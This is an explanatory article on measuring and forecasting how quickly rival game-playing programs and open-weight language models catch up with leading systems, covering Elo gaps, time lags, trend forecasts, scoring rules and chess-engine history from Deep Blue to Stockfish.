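# How quickly rival game-playing AI systems catch up with the leader, and how forecasts of catch-up are tested

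## How the gap between two systems is measured

AI researchers have long used games to measure progress, because a game has fixed rules and a clear result. Progress often comes in jumps. One team builds a system that beats all others, as IBM did in 1997 when Deep Blue defeated the world chess champion, and rivals then take months or years to match it. Something similar happens on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks for scoring AI systems. For language models, the usual comparison is between closed models, which customers can use only through the owner's service, and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

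The leader on a given date is the system with the best measured performance, and a follower is another team's system that is behind it. The distance between them can be a rating gap (the difference in rating or score on one date) or a time lag (the time between the leader first reaching a level of performance and a follower reaching it).

People use "caught up" loosely. Sometimes they mean that a follower has reached the level the leader had a year ago, although the leader has since improved. Sometimes they mean parity, where the follower is as strong as the leader on the same date. And sometimes they mean that a program has beaten every active competitor, but can't be tested against the old leader because it has been retired.

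### Elo ratings

Most measurements of strength in games use a system that Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, devised for human chess players. Each player gets one number, and only the differences between numbers carry meaning. If system A has a rating d points above system B, A's expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 100 points gives 64%, 200 points 76%, and 400 points about 91%. Ratings then move with results. In the version that *AlphaDDA* (2021) uses, a player gains 8 points for each win beyond the number the formula predicted, and loses 8 for each win short of it.

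For example, the Google laboratory DeepMind published Elo ratings for two versions of its Go program, AlphaGo, which Uberdude collected in *AlphaZero paper published in journal Science*, a 2018 Go forum thread. AlphaGo Zero was rated 5185 and AlphaGo Master 4858, a difference of 327 points. Since 10^(−327/400) is about 0.152, AlphaGo Zero should score 1/1.152, or about 87%, against AlphaGo Master.

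In their match AlphaGo Zero won 89 games and lost 11. To get from a result back to a gap, turn the formula round:

d = 400 × log10(score / (1 − score))

Winning 89 games and losing 11 implies a gap of 400 × log10(89/11), or about 363 points. The systems' ratings differ by 327 points, and chance could easily explain the discrepancy. A single 100-game match gives only a fairly rough estimate of the gap. The 95% confidence interval for the win rate runs from about 81% to 94%, which corresponds to roughly 255 to 470 rating points.

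The Elo formula gives no finite gap when one system wins every game. DeepMind (2017) reported that AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the earlier version of AlphaGo that had defeated a champion. From that score, one can infer only that the gap is at least about 600 points, at the usual 95% confidence.

A large Elo gap can also come from a small difference in the quality of play, because Elo points measure how reliably one player beats another. In *"Indefinite improvement" for AlphaZero-like engines*, another Go forum thread, lightvector built a toy model of this near perfect play. Four players very consistently lose an average of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 of a point per game to small inaccuracies. Each beats the next more than 90% of the time, so the three gaps add up to over 1,100 Elo points, although the best and worst players differ by only about a third of a point on the board. Another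 poster, moha, disputed that real players would behave like this, and lightvector claimed only that the model was hard to rule out.

### Why ratings from different places do not line up

An Elo rating describes a player's results within one pool of opponents, so it can change when the pool changes, even if the player does not. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper on training programs to play two-player games, found that the ratings of fixed agents shifted significantly when the other agents under test changed, and it warns against comparing Elo scores across papers. The starting number is also arbitrary. In *Impartial Games* (2022), a study of the matchstick game Nim, every new agent starts at 1000 and plays only earlier versions of itself, so its later rating has no relation to a chess player's. The size of a point can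 vary too. Go players in the same 2018 thread as Uberdude's table understood the European Go Federation to have adjusted its system so that 100 points always equal one amateur rank, which makes its predicted win rates differ from those of the standard formula.

Computing power matters at least as much as the pool. Go programs like AlphaGo combine a neural network that judges positions with a search that looks ahead from them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) estimated how much the search contributes for one network of KataGo, a strong open-source program. Without search, the network played like a weak professional, at about 2738 on a scale of human players. With 512 simulated continuations per move, the same network rated roughly 1,762 points higher, which is more than five times the gap between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master.

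A fair match needs equal resources, which can be made equal in several ways. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), the paper that introduced KataGo, the volunteer project Leela Zero appeared to outperform ELF, Facebook's Go program, when both searched the same number of positions. But Leela Zero's final network was twice as deep, so it needed more computation for each position, and the paper says that the ratings probably favour it unfairly. The gap might well be smaller with equal clock time on equal hardware.

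Chess engines are harder to compare because rival designs run on different kinds of machine. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone. In its matches against the chess engine Stockfish, AlphaZero ran on four of Google's specialised chips and Stockfish on 64 processor threads. AlphaZero examined 80 thousand positions a second and Stockfish 70 million. There is no agreed way to equate the computing power of the two set-ups. AlphaZero also gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did, so the measured gap depended on the time limit. The paper's training curves use one second per move and its matches one minute, so a gap measured under one limit should not be assumed to hold under the other.

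#### Self-play

Programs that learn by self-play, meaning games against themselves, are often rated from such games too, and these ratings can overstate progress. During AlphaGo Zero's training, a new network replaced the old one if it won 55% of their games, which corresponds to a lead of about 35 Elo points. A project that rated each network only against its predecessor and added up the leads would report a gain of about 3,500 points after a hundred replacements, even if many of the new networks had only learned to exploit a quirk of the previous one.

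Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2018), in *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go*, saw this happen on a 7×7 board. Their training runs kept producing networks that solidly beat the previous best, long after the style of play had stopped changing. When they matched networks from further apart in a run, they found cycles in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, sometimes by wide margins. Elo ratings cannot represent a cycle, because A cannot be rated both above and below C. The team suspected that the 7×7 board was the main cause. On the full board, they noted, Leela Zero's ratings showed some inflation, but tests against fixed opponents and older networks confirmed that the program was really improving. The follow-up paper, *SAI* (2019), still described "rock-paper-scissors" triples among the networks that such projects produce.

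The remedy is a wider set of opponents. Morandin and colleagues played every new network against a fixed panel of 15, with 100 games against each. For the 9×9 board, the project returned to Elo but spread the games over some 13,000 pairings of about 1,000 networks. *Analysis of Hyper-Parameters for Small Games* (2020) treats a round-robin tournament among finished programs as more informative than the ratings logged during training. Such a tournament takes more computation, which is presumably why training ratings remain common.

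#### Draws

In top-level chess the distortion runs the other way, making gaps look smaller. The blog post *truth from zero* (2017) reports that AlphaZero played Stockfish and finished with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. With draws counted as half a point, AlphaZero scored 64%, which corresponds to a gap of 100 Elo points. Against the shogi champion Elmo, it won 90 games, drew 2 and lost 8, for a score of 91% and a gap of about 400 points. Stockfish therefore looks four times closer to AlphaZero than Elmo does, even though Elmo won eight games and Stockfish won none. Silver and colleagues say in a footnote that frequent draws compress the Elo scale in high-level chess compared with shogi or Go. A gap of 100 points between two top chess engines may therefore reflect a dominance that would produce a gap of several hundred points in Go.

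### Systems that never met

Often two systems have never played each other, because one team never released its program or retired it early. They can then only be compared indirectly, by their results against a common opponent or test. AlphaZero and AlphaGo Master are one such pair. AlphaZero scored 61% against a smaller version of AlphaGo Zero rated about 4350, which implies a lead of about 78 points and a rating of about 4430. Uberdude put AlphaZero's rating nearer 4500. Both estimates are well below Master's 4858, and he concluded that AlphaZero was probably the weaker Go player.

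Inferring the gap between two systems through a chain of opponents assumes that Elo differences add up along the chain, but cycles on small boards, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, show that they sometimes don't. Chance errors also accumulate with each link. A 100-game match between equally strong systems measures their gap to within about 70 Elo points either way at 95% confidence. If each system instead plays 100 games against a shared opponent, the margin grows to about 100 points.

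Long chains of comparisons produce ratings that no one could check directly. AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5185 is some 1,585 points above those of the best human players, at around 3600 on the same scale. Taken literally, that gap means a top professional would score about one point in 9,000 games against it. KataGo's estimated rating of 4500 with 512 continuations per move has the same weakness. It adds 1,762 points from games among KataGo networks to a base taken from human ratings, so *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* explicitly states that it assumes transitivity. These figures are good evidence of who is stronger, but much less reliable as measurements of how much stronger.

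### From points to months

A rating gap gives the odds of a game played today. A time lag tells how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The two are linked by the leader's rate of progress:

rating gap ≈ time lag × leader's average gain per unit of time over that period

The rate has to be the leader's, because the leader covered that stretch of the scale during the lag. In a hypothetical case, the follower always reaches the leader's level exactly one year late, while the leader speeds up.

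| Year | Leader | Follower | Time lag | Rating gap | Follower's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3100 | 3000 | 1 year | 100 | 36% |
| 2 | 3300 | 3100 | 1 year | 200 | 24% |
| 3 | 3600 | 3300 | 1 year | 300 | 15% |
| 4 | 4000 | 3600 | 1 year | 400 | 9% |

The follower is as many months behind the leader as it was four years ago, but in head-to-head play it has gone from a respectable opponent to one that scores about one point in eleven games. Reporting only the lag would hide this decline.

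If the leader slows down, the performance gap shrinks even when the follower's lag in time stays constant. If the leader stops, for example because its owner ends the project, a follower one year behind reaches parity a year later without speeding up. Benchmark scores cannot exceed 100%, so near that ceiling the gap in percentage points has to shrink, whatever is happening to the underlying abilities.

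How long a follower will need to close today's gap depends on how fast it improves from now on, so neither the gap nor the lag is a forecast. The lag reflects how fast the leader improved in the past.

### The threshold method

To measure time lags on a benchmark one needs a rule for what counts as reaching a level. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of closed and open-weight language models on 17 benchmarks, uses a simple one:

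1. Fix a ladder of scores on the benchmark, for most benchmarks every 5 percentage points.
2. For each score, start a clock on the release date of the first leading-side (here closed) model to reach it.
3. Stop the clock on the release date of the first follower (here open-weight) model to reach the same score.
4. Record the elapsed time as one lag. If the same pair of models turns up at several scores on one benchmark, count it once.

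OpenAI's closed model o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, crossed several thresholds. R1, an open-weight model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek on 20 January 2025, crossed some of the same ones. The lag for each threshold that both models crossed is about 4.3 months.

The method works well only if someone has tested every important system, which is rare. If an earlier open-weight model would have crossed 50% but nobody tested it, the measured lag is too long. The analysts therefore excluded thresholds where a missing model would probably have changed the lag much. They had a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, make the first round of these judgements and overruled some of them, always to include a datapoint. Such decisions are reasonable, but they mean that a lag figure depends partly on opinion about how untested models would have scored.

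#### Which date does a lag belong to?

The 4.3-month lag between o1-preview and R1 can be dated to September 2024 or January 2025. A forward-looking lag is dated to when the leader reached a given level, and measures how long rivals took to match it from then. A backward-looking lag is dated to when the follower reached that level, and measures how old the gap was when the follower closed it. The lag is the same length either way, but it appears at a different date on a chart of lags over time, so the trend can look different.

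*How far behind are open models?* uses the backward-looking date, so a single release can produce a range of lags. Suppose the best follower jumps from 20% to 40% in one release, and the leader passed 25% fourteen months ago and 40% five months ago. The release closes old gaps along with recent ones, producing lags from fourteen months down to five. One has to go back only five months to find a leader as good as the new follower, but an average over all the lags will be higher. A reader of the analysis asked how Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, could be ten months behind on one benchmark when it was plainly closer than that to the frontier. The reply was that it had closed a gap about ten months old, which is what the method counts.

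#### Lags that have not ended

At any moment, the leader has reached some scores that no follower has. The lag at each of these scores is censored, meaning that only its minimum is known. If the leader reached a score seven months ago, for example, the lag is more than seven months. A lag is permanently censored if the contest ends or the benchmark closes before a follower reaches that score.

Leaving out censored lags seriously biases a forward-looking average toward short lags. For thresholds that the leader crossed six months ago, the only completed lags are six months or less, because slower rivals have not yet crossed them. Recent lags will therefore look short, and the field will seem to be converging even when it isn't. Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. They keep those patients in the calculation as "survived at least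 this long".

Backward-looking dates avoid that bias because every lag is complete by the time it enters the data, which is the main reason given in the analysis for choosing them. However, they leave out gaps that nobody closes. If followers stopped improving tomorrow, no new datapoints would appear, and the last measured lag would stay the same while the real one grew by a month every month. A backward-looking figure is therefore best read alongside a list of the thresholds that followers haven't yet reached and how long ago the leader reached each one.

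#### Lucky first crossings

Benchmark scores contain noise, and the first system to reach a threshold is more likely than the others to have scored above its true level. If the threshold is 50%, every system's true level is 48%, and each test has a standard error of 3 points, then each system has about a 25% chance of scoring 50% or more. If testers run ten such systems from the leading side and only two from the following side, the chance that at least one reaches the threshold is about 95% for the first group and 44% for the second. The leading side is therefore more likely to be recorded as reaching the threshold too early, which makes the measured lag too long even though the systems are equally good.

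*How far behind are open models?* acknowledges this winner's curse but does not correct for it. The paper notes that benchmarks typically test more closed models than open ones, so its estimated lags may be somewhat too long. It suggests that a more careful estimate could build on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, so that a single lucky result counts for less.

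## How a catch-up forecast is made and scored

A forecaster has to assume something about future progress to turn a measured gap into a catch-up date. Forecasters commonly extend the progress curves of the leader and follower until they cross, extend the series of past lags, look at how long earlier races took, or ask people for their judgement.

### Extending both curves

Suppose the leader has a rating of 3500 and gains 20 points a year, while the follower has a rating of 3300 and gains 120. The follower needs 200 points to reach the leader's present level, and it closes the gap between them by 100 points a year:

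time to the leader's old level = 200 / 120 = 1.67 years

time to parity = 200 / (120 − 20) = 2.0 years

The two dates are close only because the leader's rating is rising slowly. If it rose by 80 points a year, the follower would still reach 3500 in 1.67 years but would need five years to catch the leader.

The parity date depends on the difference between the two systems' rates of improvement, which is hard to estimate. If a 200-point gap closes at 100 points a year, parity comes after 2 years. At 130 points a year it comes after 1.5 years, and at 70 after 2.9, so overestimating the rate shifts the date more than underestimating it by the same amount. If the difference is zero or less, the trailing system never catches up. The starting gap is also uncertain. A 100-game match without draws measures a 200-point gap to within about 80 points either way at 95% confidence, so even if the gap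 closes at exactly 100 points a year, parity could be between 1.2 and 2.8 years away.

Extending the curves assumes that the leader and the follower will keep improving at their current rates, which is often doubtful. A follower that improves quickly because its developers copy the leader's published methods may slow down when nothing is left to copy. The leader's owner may invest more when a rival gets close. On a benchmark, a rising straight line eventually passes 100%, so the forecaster needs a curve that flattens and has to guess where it does.

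### Testing trend forecasts on old data

Backtesting measures how far trend forecasts tend to miss. A forecast is made from old data only and then checked against what happened next. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, backtested cost forecasts for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing and Japanese beer.

In their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed average amount plus a random shock:

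y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the log cost, μ is the average yearly change and n is the shock. The shocks are permanent, so one bad year raises the expected cost in every later year, whereas in an ordinary regression on time a bad year is a temporary departure from a fixed line. The forecaster estimates μ as the average of the last m yearly changes and projects forward at that rate from the latest cost rather than from a fitted line.

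The model also predicts its own errors. For a forecast τ years ahead,

expected squared error = K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the estimated standard deviation of the yearly changes. The τ term comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The τ²/m term comes from the error in the estimated trend, which does more damage the further one extends it. The fraction in front allows for having to estimate K from few data. With five past changes, the typical error is about 1.5 K one year ahead, 4.5 K at five years and 7.7 K at ten. When the horizon is as long as the record, the error in the trend contributes as much as all the future shocks together.

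Farmer and Lafond made every forecast their data allowed using five past changes each, for a total of 6,391 at horizons up to 20 years. The errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The reason seems to be that good and bad years tend to come in runs. With one extra parameter to allow for this, the predicted errors agreed with the real ones, within sampling error, at every horizon. This is slightly weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because the parameter's value (0.63) was chosen to match these same errors, while a weighted average over the individual technologies gave only 0.25. It is still some evidence, because one value had to fit all 20 horizons.

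The choice of technologies is a more serious weakness. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13, including nuclear electricity, because their costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount over the whole record. A forecaster at the time could not have known which trends would last, so the test probably makes trend extrapolation look somewhat more reliable than it is. The technologies that improved fastest also fluctuated the most, which is a reason to put wide error bars on forecasts for a fast-improving follower.

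The same method gives the probability that one technology will overtake another. Farmer and Lafond compared solar panels, whose cost had been falling by about 10% a year, with an imaginary rival that cost a third as much in 2013 and was not getting cheaper. The expected costs crossed after about 11 years. More noise in the rival's cost did not change the crossing date, but it spread the probability more widely around that date.

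Elo ratings are also logarithmic, since equal differences in rating multiply the odds of winning by equal factors. It is therefore reasonable to apply the formula to a race between game programs, although Farmer and Lafond tested it only on costs. Suppose that in the example above, the yearly change in the gap has a standard deviation of 67 points and the forecaster has five past changes. The standard error of the average change is then 67/√5, or about 30 points a year.

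| Years from now | Expected position of follower | Chance that follower is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 points behind | 9% |
| 2 | level | 50% |
| 3 | 100 points ahead | 75% |
| 4 | 200 points ahead | 87% |
| 5 | 300 points ahead | 92% |

After four years, twice the expected time, there is still a 13% chance that the follower is behind. The earlier range of 1.5 to 2.9 years was too narrow because it accounted for error in the trend but not for future shocks. If good and bad years cluster in games as they do in technology costs, the true spread is wider still.

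There is only weak evidence that replacing time with another explanatory variable would reduce these errors. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) used cumulative production instead, on the theory that costs fall as manufacturers gain experience. Its forecasts were only slightly better than those based on time, and the two methods usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

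### Extending the series of lags

A forecaster can also ignore the ratings and extrapolate from the lags. Suppose followers took 15, 12 and 9 months to match the leader's last three milestones. A straight line predicts lags of 6, 3 and 0 months for the next three. A curve that shrinks the lag by about 23% each time fits almost as well, but it predicts a lag of about four months at the third of those milestones and never reaches zero. Three lags are too few to show which curve is right, so the forecast of parity depends mostly on which curve the forecaster chooses.

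Past lags are more useful for forecasting when a follower will reach a level that the leader has just reached. The forecaster adds a typical lag to the date the leader reached that level, without estimating how fast either side is progressing. This works as long as the conditions behind the past lags persist, such as leaders publishing their methods or followers having enough computing power. Errors in the measured lags also carry over into the forecast. For instance, if the data leave out followers that have not yet caught up, the forecast date will be too early.

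### Earlier races as a reference class

Reference class forecasting predicts how a case will turn out from the outcomes of similar cases, ignoring most details of the case itself. The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg promoted it as a way to correct optimistic budgets and schedules. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes three steps: choose a class of comparable past projects, work out the distribution of their outcomes, and place the new project in that distribution.

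He illustrates it with a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The team estimated it would need 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert how long comparable teams had taken. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the others had needed seven to ten years. Kahneman's team finished eight years later.

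The 40% of teams that never finish affect the estimate of a typical completion time. An average can't be calculated when they are included, but a median can, as long as more than half of all teams finish. If the finishers are spread evenly between seven and ten years, the median is about 9.5 years, whereas the average for successful teams alone is 8.5. A forecaster who collects old races between game programs likewise has to count those that ended with the gap still open. These races are easy to forget because nothing happened at the end of them.

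Few races are well documented, and they are not independent, since the same methods and sometimes the same teams appear in several games. Flyvbjerg concedes that a good reference class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. In remarks reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Reference class forecasting* (2023), Kahneman said he was no expert on choosing a class, but guessed that Flyvbjerg would advise using more than one and thinking again if the results differ. For AI races, a forecaster could separate leaders that published their methods from leaders that kept them secret. If the two groups have very different lags, the forecast depends on which group the present leader belongs to.

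### Experts and crowds

People can consider things that past data don't contain, such as a cancelled project or a new source of funding. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* points out that their judgement may be the only basis for forecasting an emerging technology. Relying on judgement assumes that people know something relevant and report it honestly. Farmer and Lafond list herding, shared information and vested interests among the reasons this assumption fails. For several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three.

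In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared past forecasts by experts and trend models for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. The models did better overall, with ranges that included the actual costs more often and medians that were closer to them. Both methods underestimated progress for almost all the technologies, which the researchers attribute to changes across the energy sector driven by policy and by social and market forces. Trend models can't foresee such changes, and the experts didn't foresee them well enough either.

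Crowd forecasts pool many people's judgements, which cancels some individual errors but not those that everyone shares. Metaculus, a forecasting website, combines its users' predictions by taking a median that gives more weight to recent ones. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, this median is better than most individual forecasters. There is little evidence for distant events, however. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found only eight questions in the site's record that could be scored five years before they resolved. Individuals such as the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage have forecast game milestones, and so have crowds, for example on a Metaculus question about self-learning chess engines.

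### Scoring a probability

A forecaster who gives parity within three years a 75% chance isn't refuted if it fails to happen. Scoring rules make it possible to grade such statements over many questions. The simplest is the Brier score, which Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, write for one event as

Brier score = (p − y)²

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. The 75% forecast scores 0.06 if the follower catches up in time and 0.56 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is the usual baseline for knowing nothing.

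The Brier score, where lower is better, is proper, meaning that forecasters get the best average score by stating what they really believe. If the true chance is 75%, a forecast of 75% scores 0.19 on average, while an exaggerated forecast of 95% scores 0.23. Some plausible alternatives lack this property. Metaculus gives the example of scoring forecasters by the probability they placed on the actual outcome, with higher scores better. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, the honest answer of 17% then scores 0.72 on average, but 5% scores 0.80.

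Scoring better than 0.25, the score for always saying 50%, can be easy when few of the events in a set happen. If only one in ten happens, a forecaster who says 10% every time scores 0.09 without studying any of the questions. A score of 0.15 on that set is better than the score for always saying 50% but worse than the score for always giving the base rate. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, describe skill scores, which measure improvement over such a reference forecast. A perfect forecaster gets 1, one who only equals the reference gets 0, and the forecaster with 0.15 gets −0.67. They also caution against comparing scores from different sets of questions, since one set may be harder to predict.

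Checking whether a forecaster's probabilities are accurate takes many resolved questions. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to events that really happen 60% of the time. A test at the usual 5% significance level would need about 170 of these events to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the error. There have been far fewer notable races between game programs.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is 0. It penalizes false certainty much more than the Brier score does. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% improves the score by 0.009 if the event happens and worsens it by 2.3 if it does not. A forecast of 0% for something that then happens scores minus infinity.

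### Scoring a date

For a forecast of when parity will come, the logarithmic score uses the probability density on the actual date, meaning the probability per unit of time around it. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) instead asks of every possible date whether the follower will have caught up by then, and adds up the Brier scores:

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − H(t))² dt

F(t) is the stated probability of parity by time t, and H(t) is 0 before parity and 1 from then on. In this form, CRPS is measured in units of time, and lower is better. If a forecaster names a single date, CRPS is the number of years between that date and the actual date of parity.

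For example, one forecaster says parity will take exactly two years, and another spreads the probability evenly from year one to year five. If parity comes after 3.5 years, the first scores 1.5 years and the second 0.4. If it comes after two years, the first scores 0 and the second about 0.6.

Statisticians disagree about whether a forecast should get credit for a near miss. Gneiting and Raftery consider this desirable, especially when a forecast has several peaks. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) objects that CRPS favours outcomes near the forecast's median, however little probability the forecaster placed there. This matters for catch-up forecasts, which can easily have two peaks. For example, a forecaster might expect a follower to reach parity within two years if the leader releases its program, and in years eight to ten otherwise, with an even chance of each. The median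 then lies between the two periods, where the forecast places no probability. Parity after five years, which the forecaster thought impossible, gets a CRPS of 1.8 years. Parity after one year, which the forecaster thought quite likely, gets a worse score of 2.1, since lower is better. The logarithmic score for the five-year outcome would be infinitely bad. The 2020 paper recommends always including the logarithmic score in an evaluation, which seems sensible when forecasts have two peaks. For a single broad peak, CRPS is easier to interpret.

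Many forecasters give only a range, such as a 90% interval, which should contain the true date about nine times in ten over many forecasts. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) report in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that outcomes fall outside experts' ranges too often, and Meng and colleagues found that experts' ranges for costs in 2030 were generally narrower than those from trend models. A few intervals are weak evidence of calibration, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives ten has about a 7% chance that seven or fewer will contain the outcome. Scoring by coverage alone also favors vague forecasts, since a very wide interval almost always contains the true date. Gneiting and Raftery's principle is to prefer the narrowest forecasts among those that are calibrated.

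#### "Never" and "not yet"

A follower may never catch up, so a forecast of the date should reserve some probability for that. If that probability exceeds 5%, a 90% interval that leaves 5% on each side has no upper end. The CRPS can also grow without limit. If a forecaster gives "never" a 10% chance and the follower does catch up, the cumulative probability F(t) never rises above 0.9, so each year after the catch-up adds at least 0.01 to the score. The usual solution is to fix a last date in advance and calculate the score only up to that date. Metaculus treats everything beyond the end of a question's range as a single yes-or-no outcome and scores the total probability the forecaster gave it.

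Scoring forecasts before every deadline has passed can favor forecasters who predicted catch-up, because a success can be confirmed early but a failure can't be confirmed until the deadline. If twenty followers each have five years to reach parity and five succeed within two years, a forecaster who gave all twenty a 100% chance looks perfect when only the finished cases are scored. An evaluator can avoid this bias by waiting until all the deadlines have passed. If the forecasters supplied a full distribution of dates, the evaluator can instead score all twenty cases at the two-year mark, using the probability each forecaster gave to parity within two years.

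Metaculus has a version of this problem because it averages each user's score over the life of a question. A question with a deadline can resolve early only as a yes. Without a correction, users could gain by predicting close to 100% at first and lowering the number later. The site therefore gives a score of zero for the time between an early resolution and the planned closing date.

### What the question has to settle

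None of these scores means much unless everyone agrees on whether and when the event happened. The resolution criteria are the written rule that decides this, and small changes in them can move the date considerably, even if the forecast of progress is exactly right. In the example of the leader at 3500 and the follower at 3300:

| Wording of the event | Time until it happens |
|---|---|
| Follower reaches the leader's rating on the day of the forecast | 1.67 years |
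| Follower equals the leader of the day | 2.0 years |
| Follower is strong enough to score 55% against the leader of the day | 2.35 years |
| Follower equals the leader of the day, on hardware that costs it 50 rating points | 2.5 years |

The rule must also specify whether the test is a head-to-head match or a rating list, the time limit, the number of games, and whether one success is enough. A follower that is still 50 rating points behind wins a 100-game match with no drawn games about 6% of the time. If the two systems play a match every month and the first win counts, the follower may well meet the test before it is as strong as the leader. If the old leader no longer competes, the rule must state which indirect comparison counts, or the question may have no answer.

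Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend naming an authoritative source in advance, with a fall-back in case it stops publishing. They also propose testing whether a clairvoyant could tell definitively if the event had happened. "Will open-weight models catch up?" fails this test, while a question that names a benchmark, a score and a date can pass.

Someone still has to decide how a question resolves. On Metaculus, the site's administrators do this rather than the person who wrote the question. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would be selling a cultured meat dish for less than $100. Near the end of 2021, it was unclear what counted as a restaurant or as selling something regularly, and the dispute went to an arbiter.

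## Chess engines from Deep Blue to Stockfish

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5. Most experts had expected Kasparov to score at least four points out of six, according to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, a report from the time. He had won their first match 4–2 a year earlier. Deep Blue ran on purpose-built chess chips and examined about 200 million positions a second, nearly 1,000 times as many as the commercial program Fritz did on a PC.

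IBM's own history, *Deep Blue*, records that the machine went to the Smithsonian museum after the 1997 match. Kasparov asked for a deciding match and IBM refused, so the 1997 version can be judged on only six games. Its 58% score implies a lead of 58 Elo points over Kasparov, but with so few games the 95% range runs from roughly 140 points below him to 310 above.

### When ordinary computers caught up

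In 2002, two world champions disagreed about whether Deep Fritz 7, running on an eight-processor PC, was stronger than Deep Blue. Vladimir Kramnik, who was about to play Deep Fritz, said it clearly was. Garry Kasparov replied, in ChessBase's *Garry Kasparov begs to differ* (2002), that the claim couldn't be verified because Deep Blue no longer existed. Neither was neutral, because Kramnik had a match to promote and Kasparov had lost to Deep Blue. ChessBase, which published both interviews, also sold Fritz.

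Kasparov also called a win for Kramnik "pre-decided", but the match ended 4–4, even though Kramnik had been able to practise against the program beforehand. Later matches allow only an indirect comparison with Deep Blue, through human opponents whose form and preparation varied.

In *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, Regan tried to get more information from the same games by rating the moves instead of the results. Rybka 3, a strong later engine, evaluated each move, and a model fitted to thousands of human games converted the errors into a rating.

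| Year | Program | Opponent | Score | Rating from moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Deep Blue | Kasparov | 3.5/6 | 2850 ± 190 |
| 2000 | Deep Junior | Dortmund tournament | 4.5/9 | 2845 ± 165 |
| 2002 | Deep Fritz | Kramnik | 4/8 | 3055 ± 140 |
| 2003 | Deep Junior | Kasparov | 3/6 | 2855 ± 275 |
| 2003 | Fritz X3D | Kasparov | 2/4 | 2955 ± 175 |
| 2006 | Deep Fritz | Kramnik | 4/6 | 2985 ± 160 |
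| 2009 | Pocket Fritz (on a phone) | Mercosur tournament | 9.5/10 | 2905 ± 165 |

The central estimates put Deep Junior level with Deep Blue after three years and Deep Fritz ahead after five. However, the 205-point difference between Deep Fritz in 2002 and Deep Blue has an error of about 235 points either way. Regan also warns that the method really measures similarity to Rybka 3, which may favour commercial programs of a similar design.

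Rating lists give a later date. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the first computer rating above the best human rating to 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 and Kasparov's record was 2851. That date depends on how the list's organisers calibrated the ratings. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, they lowered all the ratings by 100 points in 2000 because the top programs looked too strong relative to humans. Without that correction, a program would have passed 2851 in 2002. Passing the best human rating is also different from matching Deep Blue, whose rating nobody knows. The evidence fits a lag behind Deep Blue of about three to nine years.

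### Rating lists and the turnover of leaders

The later leaders were programs that anyone could buy, so enthusiasts could play them against each other. The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) kept a rating list from 1984 to 2023, and two other lists, CEGT and CCRL, began in the mid-2000s. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that the rating of the best program on the SSDF list rose fairly smoothly from 1985 to 2007, by about 50 points a year.

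The program leading the SSDF list at year-end changed every year from 1996 to 2003, with Fritz and Chess Tiger replacing each other several times. Over the next nine years the leader changed only once, when Rybka replaced Shredder. From 2012 to 2018 it changed four times.

| Leader on the SSDF list | Year-ends on top | Margin in points | Measured against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shredder | 2003–2005 | 8 | Deep Fritz 7.0 |
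| Rybka | 2006–2012 | 60 | Fruit 2.2.1 |
| Komodo | 2013–2014 | 20 | Deep Rybka 4 |
| Stockfish | 2015 | 39 | Komodo 7.0 |
| Komodo | 2016–2017 | 32 | Stockfish 6 |
| Stockfish | 2018–2021 | 96 | Komodo 11.01 |

The margins date from around the start of each lead. Shredder's margin comes from ChessBase's *Shredder tops the computer rankings*. From 2013 on, the margins compare the new leader with the previous year's leader. The rival in the last column was not always second, so the margin over second place may have been smaller. Stockfish began using a neural network in 2020.

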